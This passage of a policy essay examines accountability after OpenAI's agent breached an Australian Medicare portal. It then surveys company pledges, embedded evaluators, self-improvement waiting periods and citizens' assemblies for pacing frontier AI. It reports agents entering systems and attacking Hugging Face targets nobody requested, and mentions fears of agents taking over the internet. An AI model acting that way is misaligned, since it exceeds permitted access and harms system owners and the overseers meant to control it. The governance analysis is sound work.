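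The police had stronger powers but did not use them. In September, Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the government's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. By November, the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation and said they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Services Australia, as the victim, could presumably have made one. An investigation might have cleared the company, but police could have asked American authorities for help obtaining documents, which the committee could not do.

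OpenAI therefore suffered embarrassment but no legal penalty, though the embarrassment had some effect. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon told the committee that the company had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI had taken 29 days to send an email after making an internal record. This is the reputational accountability that Grant and Keohane described, and it works only while the company cares what Australians think.

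The email came 83 days after the breach, and for the first 54 of those days OpenAI had not recorded what its agent had done. The committee then questioned the company within 26 days, which is quick for a parliament, though new legislation will take much longer. Most of the delay in getting an explanation came before any Australian forum knew of the breach.

The government was also slow to inform the public, waiting two weeks after the email. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The government may have had good reasons to finish securing the system first. But Australians learned of this exchange only in November, after a senator asked for the correspondence.

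### The responsibility gap

OpenAI said that its models took actions "we did not intend". The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this sort of problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour. If a lift falls because an engineer chose the wrong cable, the engineer is responsible. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of their actions.

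Australian criminal law has a version of this gap. Under the Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. A company can be guilty too, but prosecutors must show that it authorised or permitted the offence, for example through its managers or corporate culture. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law, and Albanese did not answer directly when asked. No court has considered the question. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to stop anyone from arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

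The gap is narrower than it appears, because a person can be to blame for a risk without predicting exactly what will happen. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose near a school is at fault even if they cannot know which child it will bite. OpenAI ran an agent without its usual safeguards and let it search the internet. It could reasonably have expected that an agent told to find information might look where it was not allowed. How obvious this was in June is debatable, but OpenAI could not plausibly claim surprise after the attack on Hugging Face a month later.

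Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that Matthias's gap, where nobody deserves blame, is only part of the problem. People may also be unable to explain what their system did, officials may be unable to justify an automated decision to the public, and engineers may not recognise their own obligations. The last of these fits OpenAI's late email well. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said he thought staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A clear rule about whom to call would help with that, even if it is never settled who was to blame for the breach.

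Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing AI systems, and the organisations around them, for "meaningful human control". Among other things, at least one person should understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. In OpenAI's case, that could mean deciding before an agent starts work which person must answer for it afterwards.

People can be held accountable for harm that wasn't their fault. A minister explains a department's mistakes to parliament even if she didn't make them or know about them. The law can also make people pay without proof of fault. Under Australia's Damage by Aircraft Act 1999, an operator is liable if its aircraft falls on someone's house, however carefully the crew flew it. The operator chose to fly and earns the profits, and it can buy insurance or improve its maintenance, while the person in the house can do little to prevent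 the accident. The same reasoning applies to a company that runs AI agents on the internet.

The main objection to liability without fault is that it treats careful and careless companies alike once harm has occurred. A careful company should still pay less over time because it causes fewer accidents, but the rule may discourage small developers who cannot afford insurance. Compensation also doesn't always satisfy people. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), pointed out that people often want to punish someone for a serious harm, and that when a robot causes it there may be nobody who deserves punishment. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh has called for the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, arguing that the companies are almost too rich to fine. This would give people someone to punish, but it would be unfair to executives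 who were neither dishonest nor careless.

Australia is considering a compromise, a "failure to prevent" offence. Bot Mutiny explains that it would apply to a developer whose AI model behaved harmfully, if the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Since 2024 Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, but the offence would still require some fault by the company. A court would have to decide what steps were reasonable, which is difficult while the technology and its safeguards change every few months.

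### Why the United States did not have to answer

When a foreign company is hard to reach, a government may prefer to complain to that company's own government, but international law offers limited help. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for what its own officials and institutions do. It is responsible for a private company's conduct only in special cases, such as when the company exercises governmental authority, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Under these rules, the United States is not responsible for a company's conduct just because the company is based there.

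The International Court of Justice applied this distinction to Iran after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. It did not treat the initial attack as an act of the Iranian state, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting on the state's behalf. Once Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, the militants' conduct became an act of the state. Nothing published about the Medicare breach suggests that American officials ordered it or approved of it afterwards.

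The rule protects private freedom as well as governments. If states had to answer for everything their citizens and companies did abroad, they would have a strong reason to supervise them all. But the rule also lets a government host the most powerful AI companies, collect taxes from them, and leave other countries to deal with the damage.

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to control a private company. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a private metal works in British Columbia damaged land in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible under international law and said it had to ensure that the smelter was controlled. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the fumes had been crossing the border for years. To make this argument about the Medicare breach, Australia would need to show that the United States knew or should have known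 of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. States also disagree about how far any such duty applies to harm done through computers.

### Cosmos 954

States made an exception to the ordinary rule for spacecraft. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they are internationally responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out, and they must authorise and supervise those companies. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable to pay compensation for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, so the victim has to prove fault only when the damage is to another country's object in space. "Launching state" includes a state that pays for the launch and one that provides the territory, so several states may be liable together.

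The convention was used after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada's north-west on 24 January 1978. Radioactive debris fell on a large, thinly populated area, and Canadian and American teams searched for it for months. Canada put the total cost of its operations at nearly C$14 million but claimed only C$6,041,174.70, mostly for additional expenses caused by the search and clean-up. It submitted the claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the convention's one-year deadline. Canada complained, among other things, that the Soviet Union had not warned it of the satellite's return and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor.

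The two governments settled on 2 April 1981 for C$3 million, just under half of the claim and about a fifth of the total cost. The Soviet Union did not admit liability. The settlement came more than three years after the crash and two years after the claim. The convention lets either side demand a claims commission if a year of talks fails, but neither did. Its decision would have been binding only if both had agreed to that in advance.

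Canada could at least hold a government liable, and it did not need to find out which engineer had made a mistake or whether anyone could have predicted the failure. A similar treaty for AI would let Australia claim from the United States for damage that an American company's agent caused. The United States could then recover the money from the company, and it would have a reason to supervise agents before they caused damage abroad. Deciding which state had "launched" an agent might be hard if a company trained it in one country and ran it on servers in another, but the treaty could make both states liable, as the space convention does.

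Such a treaty would have helped Australia little with the Medicare portal breach. The convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, and an agent that reads a file may cause none of these. The cost of investigating the breach might count, but Canada's claim was also largely for search and clean-up costs, and the settlement left open whether the convention covered them. The United States would also have to consent to a treaty. When states agreed the space convention, governments carried out nearly all launches, so they were mostly accepting liability for their own conduct. The United States would now have to accept liability for companies it does not run.

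### Where accountability failed

OpenAI publicly admitted, in front of elected politicians who had questioned and criticised it, that its response was "not good enough". This was recognisably accountability, even though a machine had committed the act. The ordinary meaning of the word was enough to show that OpenAI owed an explanation and had given it too late.

The rules on liability were inadequate, but they mattered less in this case than they would after a serious accident. Even if Australia had made developers strictly liable for their agents, OpenAI would have owed little compensation, because the agent did very little damage. If an agent disabled a hospital's systems, however, nobody might be criminally responsible, and the hospital might have to prove negligence against a company on another continent. The government has good reason to fix the rules before such a case occurs.

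The worst failure was that no Australian body had the power to make OpenAI report the breach. Australia's data-breach law mainly places duties on organisations that hold personal information, not on a company whose software enters someone else's system. According to The Standard, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at the October hearing that disclosure was at their discretion. The questioning that followed was possible only because OpenAI chose to report the breach by email.

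A duty to report would solve part of this problem. Had OpenAI notified Australia within 48 hours of recording the breach, the government would have known by 14 August, almost four weeks earlier. But it would still have known nothing for the first 54 days, because OpenAI did not know either. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to monitor their agents. Kwon said OpenAI now does this monitoring in real time during training, with an alarm if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

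Companies must also have a reason to obey. Suppose reporting a breach would cost a company $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and the government would discover one in twenty unreported breaches. A company that cared only about money would stay silent unless the penalty for silence exceeded $200 million. Better detection would reduce the penalty needed, which is one argument for placing independent experts inside the companies.

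Reducing the legal risk of reporting would also help. Piper Alderman explains that the parliamentary committee wants to stop regulators from using the information in compulsory reports to impose penalties, while leaving them free to investigate independently. This would give the forum more information but take away some of its power to punish. The trade-off seems worthwhile for breaches that nobody would otherwise discover, provided that a company cannot escape punishment for recklessness simply by reporting it promptly.

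Australia can impose large penalties when it chooses. In November its parliament passed a separate online safety law with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global turnover, according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), a digest from an Australian policy institute. Collecting the fine from a foreign company may be harder, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. Australia would have to rely on the company owning assets there or valuing its Australian business enough to pay. OpenAI probably does value that business, but a developer with no Australian customers could ignore the fine, and its agents could still reach Australian websites.

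## Company pledges and laws to slow frontier AI

Australia could question OpenAI only after the company's agent had entered a government system. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, should slow down before such incidents occur so that safety work could keep up. Only a handful of companies build these models, but their decisions about pace affect people everywhere, very few of whom have any say in those decisions.

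### Why the companies did not want to wait for law

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that politics was too slow for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thought that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. He worried that even the steps governments had recently taken were at least a year behind.

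He wanted Congress to require outside testing of the largest models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration requires tests of aircraft, and to let the government block a dangerous one, rather than leave companies to govern themselves. He also accepted that legislatures often have good reason to be slow. Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can take up nearly all of a company's compliance work while missing some of the biggest risks. When that happens, a company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can change a statute.

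Amodei's complaint about slow lawmaking applies more to Congress than to lawmaking in general. California and New York had already passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures, and the UN Security Council produced Resolution 1540 in only seven months.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about the same problem. thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. The employees said plainly that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which committed neither company to anything, so there was no pledge to verify or enforce.

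### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which he said was starting to happen across the industry. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet.

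He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Researchers could now learn a great deal from current models, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents.
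2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second would require an exemption for American companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei also suggested an international speed limit on self-improvement. He thought such a limit was barely possible and compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

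Researchers had worried about antitrust law before. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to stop work when tests show that a model is dangerous. They could each pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to all pause under certain conditions, or share one auditor and all pause if any company's model failed. The law could also require them to run tests and pause. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks much like a cartel, whatever its purpose, so companies need the government's help to pause together.

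Altman endorsed Amodei's proposal the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Amodei wanted companies to cooperate on setting standards without waiting for legislation. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

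### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic took 33 days to put the first step into practice. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly object to a removal, without revealing what Anthropic took out. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

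This is much more than transparency, because METR can ask questions and pass judgement, as Bovens requires of a forum. But it cannot impose consequences. It can only publish its findings and hope that customers, investors or legislators react. Unlike an ombudsman, it does not have the backing of a parliament, and no public body is obliged to act on its reports.

Amodei's model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A bank does not choose its government examiners and cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic selected METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*,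 said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. thezvi complained that the companies had withheld some of the access they had promised evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic says evaluators must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it for money. That removes one motive for leniency, but an evaluator may still want to stay on good terms with the company that gave it access. Who chooses the evaluator seems to matter more than who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The federal office that supervises America's national banks is also funded largely by fees from those banks, but they do not pick the examiners.

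### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press reported that it also covered internal controls and a board committee, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

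The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. It might anger the president, which a company that needs export licences or government contracts would want to avoid. But the president's reaction need not depend on how careful a company is, so companies have a reason to please him, and that may not require keeping their promises.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, and proposed a law for frontier companies that would leave smaller ones alone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

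1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. They would have to report serious incidents.
2. *Testing and audits.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
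3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to give outsiders access like an employee's.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones.
5. *Pacing.* Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the levels, for which Amodei suggests no figures.

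Under the law, companies would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with every rule. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. This seems to be a change from Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have let federal law displace state law on the safety functions it covered.

### How the waiting period would work

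Companies already use AI to write code for the next generation of AI. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks no current model can do this, but that one may be able to in the near future. He proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away, because the wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build another.

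The rule would matter more as research became more automated. Suppose a company needs six months to develop each new model and can do nothing towards the next one during a 90-day wait. The cycle grows to about nine months, so the company produces a third fewer models. If AI cut the development time to one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle to about four months, and the company would produce three-quarters fewer. However fast the AI worked, a model could help to build its successor at most about four times a year under a 90-day wait, or six times under a 60-day one.

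The company would keep working during the wait, using its previous model. It could also train a series of models, each falling just short of counting as much more capable than the last. Somebody outside the company would have to decide how large an improvement counted, and the strictness of the rule would depend on that decision.

Anthropic adopted its own, weaker version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on more capable ones. This rule alone would still allow up to 26 rounds of self-improvement a year. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei describes these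 measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know whether the delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its precautions are good enough. It also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. METR's staff may be able to check some of this from inside the company. But the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Its investors were therefore best placed to hold it to account for what it said about the delay. Anthropic owed them an accurate statement, but it had no duty to them to slow down.

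Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article also notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If rivals keep going, Anthropic's delay may change who leads without slowing the frontier much. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay and two more on 9 November. It has since withheld new frontier models from general release until it can better detect misuse.

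### What Altman and Brockman proposed

Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a short statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each level of capability. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

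They suggest defining the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. (Models actually predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

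Two companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and divide it the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that comparing companies is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

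Altman and Brockman want AI developers to work together on common standards, but they do not say who would set the first threshold, check whether a company had crossed it, or punish one that had. They give governments no particular role. They write that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", but they do not explain how society would answer it or make a company follow the answer.

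Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were more specific in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which they wrote with Ilya Sutskever. They expected that the world would eventually need an international authority, like the one for atomic energy, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. The shorter 2026 statement does not prove that they have abandoned this idea, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation in September. But without a body of this kind, each company would decide for itself whether it had kept within the limit.

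### By what right does a company set the pace?

A company does not need permission to slow its own work, because nobody has a right to receive Anthropic's next model by a particular date. But if its systems are as dangerous as its leaders say, a company that chooses to delay for six weeks rather than six months leaves everyone else to bear the remaining risk. A voluntary delay may reduce the risk, but it does not give the company a right to impose what remains.

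The companies' best claim is that they know their systems better than anyone else. On Raz's account of authority, that might be a reason to defer to their engineers about whether a model is ready for a particular test, but not about how much danger the public should accept in return for new medicines or higher profits. Engineers have no special knowledge of that, and their employer gains more from some answers than from others. Amodei seems to agree, since he wrote in June that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. One check he mentioned is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but the public does not choose its trustees.

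The argument from urgency works well for a temporary delay, because companies can reverse it and Congress remains free to do something else. As with emergency powers, the argument weakens the longer companies keep deciding alone.

The companies' strongest reply is that they are asking for laws that would bind them. A company that asks for a regulator able to stop it is not claiming a right to rule. The strength of this reply depends largely on the law the company asks for. Anthropic has also lobbied for a draft bill. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, describes it based on a report by Politico. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model threatened to cause $1 billion in damage or to kill or injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report such a danger to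 the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could order the company to stop.

Sending the decision to a judge protects companies from a president who wants to punish a critic or help a friend, a danger Amodei raised in June. But it delays action in an emergency, and a high threshold for damage excludes many serious harms. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that companies might pay their own evaluators. Amodei's November principles are broader because they would also let regulators stop a model's training or its use inside the company.

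None of these proposals requires a new concept of accountability, because a truly independent evaluator and a regulator with meaningful penalties would meet the existing definition. Amodei used the term too loosely in June when he described public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should". Worried citizens cannot summon him, demand documents or remove him, though they may persuade Congress to create a body that can.

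### Regulatory capture

A regulator has been captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Critics suspect AI companies of trying to capture their regulators in advance. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that Amodei wanted rules only companies with many lawyers could follow, and that Amodei had said nothing about keeping the regulator honest. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold back China, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

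Large companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their rivals more. In 2009 Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, backed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, while competitors complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead. Regulation could favour large AI companies in a similar way. If audits and evaluators cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on them, and one with $1 billion would spend 10 per cent.

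Amodei's exemption for smaller companies answers part of this objection, though a newcomer would still face the full cost as it approached the frontier. Congress could also scale the requirements to a company's means. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would base audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that disobeyed.

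The waiting period is hard to explain as protection for the leading companies, because it would last equally long for every company it covered and would most slow those with the best models, giving others time to catch up. The greater danger of regulatory capture is in the details, such as who licenses the evaluators, what counts as safety work, and where an agency sets the capability levels. Anthropic and OpenAI will have far more people working on those questions than any citizens' group. Suspicion of their motives is a reason to give other people a say in the details, but it does not show that the rules are bad.

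Other critics think the rules are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, responded to Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei was also asking for laws, but to slow the companies down rather than stop them.

### Did the 2026 elections give anyone a mandate?

Americans elected all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026. A politician who claims a mandate on AI claims that voters authorised a particular policy. Winning an election does not show this unless the candidates offered different AI policies and voters knew about them and cared enough to choose accordingly.

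Those conditions were hard to meet. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed, and the House was due to recess until after the election. Voters therefore had little chance to judge members on their votes on frontier AI.

An election result can also hide what voters think about a single issue. Suppose 55 out of 100 voters elect a candidate because they like her economic policy, and she also opposes limits on AI. If 30 of her voters and 40 of her opponent's 45 voters want limits, she wins even though 70 of the 100 disagree with her about AI. A poll about AI alone could reveal that disagreement.

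Even a majority in Congress with a clear mandate to slow AI might be unable to overcome a veto by Trump, who was not on the ballot in 2026. In September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If he vetoed a bill to slow frontier AI, an override would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone voted, that would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators could block a bill that every other member of Congress supported.

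A veto would not show that voters opposed the law. When they elected Trump in 2024, they had not seen the incidents of 2026 or been asked about a waiting period for self-improving AI. The veto would still be lawful, because the Constitution divides the right to make laws between the president and Congress. Any accountability would have to come afterwards. Voters could not vote Trump out, because he cannot run for a third term, but they could vote against his party.

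Even an election fought entirely over AI would leave out people in other countries. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, have proposed a citizens' assembly as an alternative to letting companies set the pace of AI development.

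## A global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang published their proposal on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for frontier AI development to slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), they argue that the companies cannot slow down just by agreeing to, because their race is part of a larger one between the United States and China. Each government fears that restraint would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use that fear as their main argument against binding rules, an argument the companies would lose if the race between governments ended.

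### Why they see a stag hunt

People often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think this race is more like a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is progress slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gains by racing on alone.

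The numbers below are only illustrative. They show how much one company gains from each outcome in the two games.

| The company | Its rival | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows down | Races | 0 | 0 |

The games differ in one number, the value of racing while the rival slows down. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is the best outcome, so the company should race whatever it expects its rival to do. In the stag hunt, its best choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. If the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the company should slow down when p is above two-thirds. Having more rivals makes a slowdown harder to sustain. If any one of five rivals could spoil it, and each is 90 per cent likely to keep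 to it independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, which is below the two-thirds threshold.

On this view, the companies need assurance more than coercion, and no world authority has to force them to stop. But the payoffs depend on what each player believes. A government that expects to control a superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage from it would put a 5 in the payoff table where Landemore and Tang put a 3, and watching its rivals more closely would not change its mind. Landemore and Tang reply that the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That should persuade anyone who takes the danger seriously, but Trump has called the danger a hoax, and cooperation in a stag hunt fails if even one player is determined to race.

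### Who could be the witness?

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness all the players believe. Outside evaluators can do some of the verification, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a favourable report would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier companies and national governments.

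Choosing the members by lot would prevent Washington and Beijing from filling the assembly with their own supporters. But the members would not be experts who could inspect a data centre, so they would depend on evaluators for the facts, and a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust the assembly. The members' independence from governments would also be hard to secure. About 17 per cent of the world's people live in China, so a representative assembly of 100 would have about 17 members who would return home to a government that punishes dissent.

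The assembly could choose different speeds for different kinds of AI. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets on a Japanese television programme, as SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records. Tang wanted safe uses such as translation to keep accelerating and to receive the computing power that would otherwise go to poorly understood systems.

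In August, Landemore gave a timetable for a broader consultation in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would have preferred a global process held in person, which she, Sorota and Tang had urged in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), but she feared there might not be time. She proposed instead that AI companies begin by using their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, and people would then discuss it with one another online. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible, before a global assembly ratified, amended or replaced the text. She thinks the UN should convene the global assembly.

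Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the finished text would not be enforceable in court, but governments and campaigners could invoke it. Landemore expects that a state refusing to take part would be shut out of joint safety research and favourable arrangements for buying chips. Shutting it out of the chip arrangements would require the cooperation of the few countries that control the supply, most importantly the United States.

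She accepts that chatbot users may not represent humanity. American companies do not officially offer these chatbots in mainland China, so the quickest stage could miss many people in one of the two countries whose AI race matters most. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. That is a fair defence of rules that people can amend, but it would not excuse leaving someone out of an irreversible decision.

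### Representing people without an election

The idea that a body can represent people by resembling them is much older than AI. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes Mirabeau, who in 1789 compared a representative body to a map that keeps the proportions of the land. Elections are poor at producing such a body because the winners tend to be richer, better educated and more confident than the people who vote for them.

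Landemore built a theory of democracy on this point in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that representation is democratic because everyone has an equal chance to become a representative, and that a lottery provides this better than an election. She also thinks a varied group often solves problems better than a group of similar experts. But being typical does not by itself give someone the right to decide for others, so she looks for a further source of authority, such as a majority vote to set up the assembly.

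The philosopher Cristina Lafont made the best-known objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Suppose an assembly spends months studying AI and votes for a two-year pause. Its members began as a sample of the public, but after learning so much they may no longer think as the public does. If their decision binds everyone, people outside the assembly must defer blindly, because they did not hear the arguments and cannot remove the members. Sharing a member's age, sex and country does not help much, since a farmer in Kenya has no guarantee that the Kenyan farmer in the assembly shares her values.

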